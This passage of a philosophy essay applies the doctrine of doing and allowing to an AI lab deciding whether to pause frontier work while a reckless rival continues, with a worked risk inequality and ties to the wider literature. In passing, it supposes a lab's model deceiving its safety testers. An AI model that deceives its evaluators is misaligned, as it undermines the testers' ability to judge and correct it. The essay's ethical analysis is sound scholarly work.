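A rival whose leaders sincerely believe their model is safe may still be in that position. If they believe it because they skipped the tests that would have shown otherwise, they could have known better, and the asymmetry should hold. The asymmetry is much less secure if they tested the model carefully and nobody could have expected them to find the fault. Bazargan-Forward accepts that a good excuse can leave the person who intervened less accountable than the person who made the intervention possible.

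The careful lab may know more than its rival. For example, it might have watched one of its own models deceive testers in a way the rival has never seen. A guide who knows a bridge is rotten and goes home without mentioning it can't put all the blame on the driver who takes a busload of passengers across. Hart and Honoré's principle would not help the lab here either, because the rival's choice would be uninformed.

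The lab can change this by sharing what it knows. If the rival reads the evidence and carries on, it can no longer claim to have been mistaken, and the lab can more fairly say that the rival made its own decision. A lab that pauses because its models frighten it therefore has a strong reason to explain exactly why, at least privately if publishing the details would help people misuse the models.

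### "Others will build it anyway"

AI companies more often cite their rivals' choices as a reason to keep building. They argue that if someone else will build the same dangerous model, it makes no difference whether they build it first.

Howard-Snyder's assassin Sassan could say the same, because a second assassin, Baxter, would have shot their victim, Victor, if Sassan had hesitated. Sassan knows he could turn his gun on Baxter instead, but quickly dismisses the idea. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard changes the story so that Baxter stands behind a bulletproof shield and Sassan cannot save Victor, but Sassan still kills Victor if he shoots him.

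Someone can do or allow a harm without affecting whether it happens, and Woollard thinks people go wrong here because they assume otherwise. Philosophers of causation have long known that a cause can bring something about even when a back-up was ready to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Howard-Snyder in which an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way. Howard-Snyder says Hans's presence "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

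A lab's excuse that others would have built the same model may still matter to someone who judges only by outcomes, because it implies that stopping would have saved nobody. But the excuse doesn't turn what the lab did into something it merely allowed, just as Baxter's presence doesn't do so for Sassan. It also leaves out the option that Sassan put aside. A lab that is sure others will build the dangerous model can try to stop them, for instance by supporting a law that would bind every developer.

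A lab that claims to restrain its rival is arguing that its work makes a large difference to the outcome, whereas "others will build it anyway" implies that its work makes none. Suppose Sassan is a poor shot and Baxter never misses. Sassan takes the job because Baxter will leave once Sassan has fired, which gives Victor a one in three chance of surviving. Sassan may still be wrong to shoot, but unlike in the original case, he can say that he improved Victor's chances.

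A company can combine the two arguments by saying that others will build superintelligence whatever it does, but will build it more safely if it takes part. These claims are consistent, but the company needs separate evidence for the second, and it has to show that its work replaces some of the danger from its rivals. If Baxter is going to fire no matter what, a second gunman with poor aim only makes things worse for Victor. Likewise, if the reckless rival will release its model whether or not the careful lab releases one, the public faces the danger from both.

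That the catastrophe would have happened anyway is no better an excuse for pausing. Suppose the careful lab was holding back one rival, which causes a catastrophe after the lab pauses. The lab then learns that a third company, which it had never restrained, would have caused a similar catastrophe a week later. Woollard thinks it is a small step from Sassan's case to the conclusion that people can also allow a harm that a back-up cause would have produced. If so, the lab still allowed the catastrophe its rival caused.

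### When the lab helped to create the threat

All this assumes that the rival's programme is independent of the lab, as Foot's account requires for merely allowing harm. But ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that companies behind the frontier may have gained months of progress from the leaders. If the reckless rival copied the careful lab's training methods and trained its own models on the answers of the lab's models, then the lab helped create the threat that would remain after it paused.

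Jason Hanna and Ingmar Persson have written about people who can still prevent harm that their own conduct is about to cause. In Hanna's main example, a woman put a lethal dose of poison in a teapot this morning. A man drinks from it every afternoon and will die today unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she lets the poisoning become a killing, though her silence itself doesn't kill him.

Hanna uses two comparisons to judge how serious it is to let yourself do harm. In the first, the woman who endangered the tea drinker can warn that person or save two strangers from drowning, but not both. It seems that she must warn the tea drinker, although someone who had endangered none of them should normally save two people rather than one. Letting yourself do harm therefore seems harder to justify than merely allowing harm.

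In the second comparison, two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by running over a stranger who is trapped on the road. It seems she must not do this. But if letting the two die were as bad as killing them, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing two, and she should run over the stranger. So letting yourself do harm seems easier to justify than doing it.

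Persson doubts that anyone can defend both judgements. If the defence rests on what she does now, he finds it mysterious why the present should be so important. If it rests on the killing being hers, he detects "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about her own wrongs than about equally serious wrongs by others. More broadly, according to a review, *Ingmar Persson, From Morality to the End of Reason* (2014), he thinks that a wholly rational morality would not treat harming people as worse than allowing the same harm.

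Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, offers a way to keep both judgements. She treats the woman's silence as an unusual case of allowing harm, worse than an ordinary one because we have special obligations to people we have wronged. The woman wronged the tea drinker when she put his life at risk, so she owes him more than she owes the drowning strangers. But owing him a remedy doesn't entitle her to kill a third person to provide it. Unruh also considers putting such cases in a category of their own, which she jokingly calls "dallowing", but thinks this would raise more questions than it answered.

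If she is right, the careful lab's past does not make its pause a case of doing harm. The lab would still be allowing the catastrophe, but it would need a better reason for allowing it than a company that had never helped the rival would.

The lab's contribution differs from the poisoner's in that the rival chose both to copy the lab's methods and to use them carelessly, whereas the tea drinker doesn't know he is about to swallow poison. If the lab paused and a catastrophe followed, it would have let its earlier work enable the catastrophe, which is presumably somewhat easier to justify than letting that work cause one directly. Even so, someone who carelessly left the keys in a bulldozer and then saw a vandal climbing into it would have more reason than a passer-by to call the police.

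### If the lab was not at fault

A method that helped the rival may have looked harmless when the careful lab published it. Unruh does not think this would free the lab of responsibility. Suppose the woman had poisoned the tea by accident, because one of the people about to drink it had mislabelled the sugar jar. Once she finds out, it still seems that she should save them before saving strangers. Unruh compares her to a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every precaution. He isn't to blame, but we expect him to take some responsibility for what happened.

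Some would demand less of those who are not at fault. *Reparative Justice* (2018) argues that justice can shift the burdens of wrongful harm from the victims to those who caused it or were complicit in it. This requires less fault than punishment does, because the aim is to benefit people who have suffered unjustly, but it still requires some. By that standard, a lab that ignored clear warnings that rivals were copying its models would owe more than one that published an ordinary-looking paper years before anyone saw the danger.

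The lab may also be unsure whether it helped the rival. Unruh imagines that the woman can't remember whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either pour the tea away before five people drink it or save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks she may pour the tea away, and perhaps must, even if she is only 75 per cent sure that it is poisoned. On those odds, pouring it away would save fewer than four people on average, while helping the strangers would save five. Unruh's judgement suggests that the careful lab could not ignore its past just because nobody can prove how much the rival gained from it. But the tea is either poisoned or not, while a lab can speed up a rival by a week or by a year, and it would owe much less for a week.

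The people who run the lab may have changed since it released the methods in question. Unruh thinks an institution can still let itself do harm after such a change, because a government that fails to limit climate change may be, in an important sense, the same one that paid for coal-fired power stations 50 years earlier. A city council lets itself do harm if it declines to replace faulty railway switches it once bought cheaply. A campaign group that could have pressed the council to act, but had no part in buying the switches, only allows the harm. So the careful lab would keep its obligations under a new chief executive. But if its founders had developed the method at a previous employer, the obligation would fall on them and on that employer more than on the lab.

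### Whether the lab owes more frontier work

One might think that if the lab helped create the danger, it must stay at the frontier to hold the rival back rather than pause. Hanna describes a similar case. Last week, a woman started something that is now about to kill five people. Five minutes ago, she pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else. She can now press a second button, which would cancel both the rescue and the killing.

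The careful lab's earlier work would correspond to what the woman did last week. Its present work corresponds to pressing the first button, since it restrains the rival but endangers other people, and a pause corresponds to pressing the second. Hanna expects believers in the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing to say that the woman must press the second button. It would be odd to forbid her to start the killing but let her allow it to continue when she could easily stop it. Unruh thinks one could reply that the five are now safe, and that the woman may not put them back in danger.

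That reply is weaker in the lab's case. The woman has pressed the first button once, and the five will live without her doing anything more. The lab restrains the rival only while it stays at the frontier, so it would have to repeat its act with every new model, and each training run would create another threat. Hanna's comparison with the stranger on the road suggests that the lab is not permitted to create new threats simply to undo the effects of its past.

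The comparison is not exact, because the stranger would certainly die, while the lab's next model might harm nobody. If that model posed only a slight danger and the rival would almost certainly cause a catastrophe without it, the lab's past would give it an extra reason to continue, one that a company with a cleaner record would not have. But the lab would also have to stop making the original problem worse. If the rival learned from each new model, the lab would keep adding to that problem by staying at the frontier.

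The lab has other ways to make amends, and most of them endanger nobody. The poisoner only has to give a warning, and the lab could likewise tell governments what the rival copied and what the rival can probably do now. It could also make its existing models harder to copy, pay for independent examiners to test the rival's models, or give its filters to anyone who will use them. On the usual view, as Hanna describes it, wrongdoers must "mitigate, prevent, or offset" the harm they have done, which doesn't commit them to a particular remedy.

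These remedies may have to be expensive. As Unruh (2020) reports in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Woollard thinks people must make greater sacrifices to save someone whom their own past behaviour has endangered. A lab that made large profits from the models its rival copied would have little reason to object to spending those profits on containing the result. It should also fund this before it supports other good causes, even ones that would save more people for the same money, just as the poisoner must warn the tea drinker before she rescues the two swimmers.

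If nothing but more frontier work could restrain the rival, though, the lab would have a stronger duty to continue that work than a bystander would have to begin it. It would still be a duty to repair harm, which on Unruh's account is weaker than the duty not to cause more harm.

A lab that plans to resume training after a pause can act before it incurs any new obligations. Hanna imagines a woman whose illness will make her violent in her sleep if untreated. It seems that she should buy an expensive drug for it, even though she could prevent more harm by donating the money. Hanna thinks this is a problem for anyone who bases such duties on making amends, because the woman has not yet wronged anybody. Unruh replies that we also have obligations to people we can foresee wronging, and compares the woman to someone prone to drunk driving, who should book a taxi before going out. The careful lab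 can foresee that rivals will try to copy its next model, so it should find a way to prevent copying before it starts training again.

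## When the classification changes what the lab should do

Even if the careful lab's leaders accept everything Rickless says about barriers, they would still need to know how much danger each company poses, and how much less a harm counts if the lab only allows it, to decide whether to pause. The example below uses invented numbers to show how these considerations combine.

### A worked example

If the careful lab continues frontier work, let *p* be the chance that it causes a catastrophe and *q* the chance that the rival does. If the lab stops, its chance drops to zero and the rival's rises by *D*. Assume that these chances are small and that at most one of the catastrophes can happen, so we can add the chances.

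Next, we weight each chance by whether the lab would do, allow or enable the harm. Harm it does has a weight of 1, harm it allows *a*, and harm it enables *e*, where *a* ≤ *e* ≤ 1. We use *e* for the weight on the lost restraint even when discussing philosophers who would classify that loss as allowing or doing harm.

Whether the lab continues or stops, it allows the rival's existing risk. Continuing also risks harm by the lab itself, while stopping adds the risk the lab's work was suppressing.

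- Continuing scores *p* + *aq*.
- Stopping scores *aq* + *eD*.

A lower score is better. Since *aq* is in both scores, it cancels, and stopping is better exactly when *eD* < *p*.

Suppose *p* is 2%, *q* is 6% and *D* is 3%. The total risk is 8% if the lab continues and 9% if it stops, so someone who cared only about the total would continue. But stopping scores better whenever *e* is below 2/3. If *e* is 1/2, the three extra points of risk from the rival count as 1.5, which is less than the two points the lab would impose by continuing.

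If *D* is 1%, stopping is better at every permitted value of *e*, because it also lowers the total risk. If *D* is 10%, stopping is better only when *e* is below 0.2. If the lab has been speeding up its rival, as the evidence about copying suggests a leading lab might, *D* is negative. Stopping then reduces the danger from both companies, so there is no conflict.

The classification therefore matters only when *D* is larger than *p* but too small to justify continuing at the lowest permitted weight. If *a* were 1/5 and *p* were 2%, *D* would have to be between 2% and 10%.

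Because *q* cancels, the danger from the rival is not in itself a reason to continue. If a rival has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe whatever the careful lab does, that risk gives the lab no reason to stay at the frontier. The number that matters is how much more dangerous the rival would become if the lab stopped, and a lab that defends its work by describing how reckless its rival is has left that number out.

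### What each view suggests for *e*

Only consequentialists give a number. The other views imply at most how *e* compares with *a* and 1, and that comparison can depend on what the lab does when it stops.

| View | Weight if the lab only stops training models | Weight if the lab deletes a working safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rickless | *a* | *a* |
| McMahan | *a* | 1, if the safeguard needed nothing more from the lab |
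| Woollard | *a* | *a* if the safeguard was the lab's own, 1 if it belonged to the public |
| Hanser | *a* | *a* if the lab owned the safeguard, more if it did not |
| Hall | *a* | No general value, because it depends on who had a right to the safeguard |
| Barry and Øverland | *a*, if stopping involves no relevant action | Between *a* and 1 |
| Consequentialists | 1 | 1 |

Consequentialists also set *a* at 1, so they think the lab should stop only if *D* is smaller than *p*. Barry and Øverland rank enabling between allowing and doing, but that ranking doesn't determine whether *e* is nearer to *a* or to 1. If the lab helped the rival reach the frontier, Hanna's poisoned-tea cases suggest a weight somewhat above *a*, though still below 1.

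For McMahan, different parts of *D* can have different weights. Suppose that two of the three extra points of risk come from the lab's absence from the market, and the third comes from the lab deleting a service that screens the rival's models and would keep running without the lab's help. Leaving out *aq*, stopping then scores 2*a* + 1 against 2 for the lab's own risk, so stopping is better only if *a* is below 1/2. If the lab leaves the service running, *D* falls to 2% and stopping is better for any *a* below 1, which makes the pause much easier to justify.

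### Whether ordinary judgements can supply the numbers

We might try to work out *a* from cases. The rescue worker in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* must not push a boulder at one man to save two. If killing one person counts as 1 and allowing two deaths counts as 2*a*, that judgement requires *a* to be below 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Kamm's in which you are driving five people to hospital for an antidote before a plague of poisonous snakes arrives, and you can get there in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. Running them over seems wrong, and that judgement requires *a* to be below 1/5.

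But suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think he may turn it, including more than 95 per cent of the many hundreds of students Norcross has asked (*Off Her Trolley?*, 2008). If they are right, *a* must be at least 1/5, so no single value of *a* fits both this case and the snakes.

One response is to reject one of the judgements. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the bystander case, decided in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley. She imagined that he could also turn it onto himself, and argued that since few of us would do that, we are not entitled to turn it onto a stranger. Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand such an extreme sacrifice, but that we still have strong reasons to limit the damage. Thomson's argument would count against a careful lab that could have halved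 the risk from its own models by giving up some of its profits, but imposed the full 2% on the public instead.

These judgements may also be too unstable to measure anything. When Norcross first asks students about killing a healthy man for his organs, far fewer then approve of turning the trolley. He has also tried a case of Peter Unger's in which a trolley is heading for six people. He let half of each class choose between doing nothing, turning the trolley towards three people, stopping it with another trolley carrying two, and stopping it by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. Between 75 and 85 per cent of these students said that using the large man was permissible. The other half could only do nothing or use the large man, and in all but one class 65 to 75 per cent of them said they had to do nothing. Yet both halves said that the two extra options made no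 moral difference. The number of worse plans that advisers list might similarly sway a board deciding whether to pause.

Descriptions can have a similar effect. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 72 per cent chose a plan that would certainly save 200 people over a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the same plan as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. We could likewise describe *D* as three points of risk that a pause adds or as three points that the lab's work removes. Kamm replies that the snake case still supports the distinction between doing and allowing, since everyone in it stands to lose their life. Colombo thinks the distinction is a reliable guide in standard cases but less reliable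 in unusual or underdescribed ones. The careful lab's choice is probably both unusual and underdescribed.

### Whether moral factors add up

Even if we found a value of *a* that was right for one case, it might be wrong for the next. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. Rachels's bathtub cases seem to show that the difference between killing and letting die contributes nothing, while other pairs, such as the two boulder cases, seem to show that it contributes a lot. These results contradict each other if the difference always contributes the same amount. Kagan also asks why moral factors should combine by addition instead of multiplication or some other function.

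Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks this objection defeats only a naive kind of addition. On a view inspired by Kant, happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious, so it seems to have no fixed value to add to the value of the person's character. Brown says the naive method adds the values of two claims even when they overlap, which counts the shared part twice. For example, "snow is white and snow is white" would have to be worth twice as much as "snow is white", but they are the same claim, so both would have to be worth nothing. If we avoid this double counting, we can write almost any ranking of complete outcomes as a sum, including the Kant-inspired one.

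This doesn't help the careful lab much. If sums can fit almost any set of verdicts, we can usually find a value of *e* that matches what we already think about a particular pause, but that gives us no reason to use the same value for a different pause. The inequality shows how a verdict depends on *e*, but we need other arguments to decide what *e* should be.

Kamm thinks that a property can have different effects in different contexts, and she calls this the Principle of Contextual Interaction. If she is right, the difference between killing and letting die could matter greatly in the mountain case and not at all in Rachels's bathroom cases. Norcross objects that people can say this about any pair of cases. Both of Rachels's cases happen in bathrooms, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that we can learn nothing from them about killings elsewhere. Anyone who thinks that a distinction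 matters only in some contexts therefore has to explain why.

For the careful lab, one explanation is that Quinn's worry about people being at the disposal of others is weaker when both companies endanger the same people. This would move *a* and *e* towards 1 for a threat to everyone, but not for a disaster confined to one region. With *p* at 2% and *D* at 3%, the lab should continue if *e* is 0.9 and stop if *e* is 0.4. So it might have to pause when the risk is a regional disaster but continue despite a risk of human extinction, because in the extinction case a pause would make everyone less safe.

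### What it takes to justify continuing

The scores treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, in the way that two deaths are worse than one. For Quinn, doing harm is harder to justify because the right against it is stronger, not because it adds extra badness to a total.

By continuing, the lab imposes a risk of *p* on people who have not agreed to it, so it has to prevent enough risk to justify that. Restated this way, the inequality requires *D*, the risk the lab prevents, to be at least *p*/*e*. If *e* is 1/2, the lab must prevent two points of risk for every point it imposes. In the original example, it prevents only 1.5, so continuing is not justified.

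If the lab prevents enough risk, it may continue, but it is not necessarily required to. Suppose *D* is 10%, so the lab prevents five points of risk for each one it imposes. With *e* at 1/2, continuing scores clearly better than pausing. On Quinn's account, this shows only that people's right not to be harmed does not rule out continuing. Whether the lab has to continue depends on their weaker right to be helped, and on how much its leaders would have to sacrifice to help them.

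### When a great deal is at stake

Some people who accept the doctrine think it can be overridden when the difference in harm is large enough. On this threshold view, you may not kill one person to save two, but you might be allowed to kill one to save a million. *The Limits of Self-Defense* discusses a related standard for someone who can fend off an attacker only by killing an innocent bystander. According to the paper, the harm to the bystander must be substantially less than the harm it prevents. One death is not substantially less bad than another, so the killing would be disproportionate.

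What the lab should do depends on whether the threshold is a ratio or a number of lives. A ratio works much like *e*, and the 2% risk the lab would impose probably isn't "substantially less" than the 3% risk it would prevent. But if the catastrophe would kill all of the about eight billion people alive today, lowering the total risk from 9% to 8% would prevent 80 million expected deaths. Someone who thought that saving a million lives overrode the doctrine would tell the lab to continue.

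Imposing 160 million expected deaths to prevent 240 million has the same ratio as killing two people to save three. It is hard to see why the doctrine should protect the two people but not the 160 million. A defender of the fixed number could reply that the difference of 80 million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in history, and that no right is strong enough to require us to accept it.

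A fixed threshold is also too easy to reach if expected deaths count towards it. The figure of 160 million is an expected number of deaths, since the lab would be taking a 2% chance of killing everyone and a 98% chance of killing nobody. If the threshold is a million expected deaths, a difference of one eightieth of a percentage point in the risk of extinction is enough to reach it. The lab would then have to set the doctrine aside in almost every decision about extinction and compare total expected deaths.

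### Why the lab's own estimates may favour continuing

Comparing the totals is only as reliable as the lab's estimates of *p* and *D*. The lab earns money by continuing, so it has an incentive to underestimate *p* and overestimate *D*. Its leaders could do this without lying. *Moral reasoning* (Pizarro, 2007) describes evidence that people deceive themselves and manipulate apparently fair procedures for personal gain. The lab's risk assessment could go wrong in a similar way if its staff questioned alarming results more closely than reassuring ones.

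Who works at the lab can also bias its estimates. People who think its models are very dangerous are more likely to quit or never apply, so those who remain will tend to give a lower *p*. A similar selection effect can occur across labs. Suppose five labs each have a true *p* of 4% and a true *D* of 3%, and their honest estimates err in both directions. Labs that overestimate the danger from their own models are more likely to pause, while those that put *p* at 2% may continue. The labs still at the frontier will then tend to be the ones that underestimated the danger.

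Experience does little to correct these mistakes. Suppose a lab has released ten models without a catastrophe. If each had a 2% chance of causing one, the lab had about an 82% chance of releasing all ten without a catastrophe. If each had a 10% chance, it still had about a 35% chance. Ten safe releases are only weak evidence for the lower figure, and weaker still if the next model will be far more capable. The lab also cannot observe *D* while it continues, because it never sees how the rival would behave if the lab paused. It may be tempted to use *q* instead, since it can point to things the rival has already done.

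These biases could matter more than the choice of *e*. Suppose the lab estimates *p* at 2% and *D* at 3%, but the true figures are 4% and 1.5%. If *q* is still 6%, the total risk is 10% if the lab continues and 7.5% if it stops, so it should stop at every permitted value of *e*.

Researchers who have just watched a model deceive its testers may instead overestimate *p*, and a company that is behind schedule may exaggerate the danger to explain the delay. Outside evaluators could make their own estimates, but they would also have to guess what the rival would do.

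Suppose a consequentialist expects the lab to estimate *p* at half its true value and *D* at double. They could require the lab's estimate of *D* to be at least four times its estimate of *p* before letting it continue. This is the same test as setting *e* at 1/4, and the lab in the original example would fail it.
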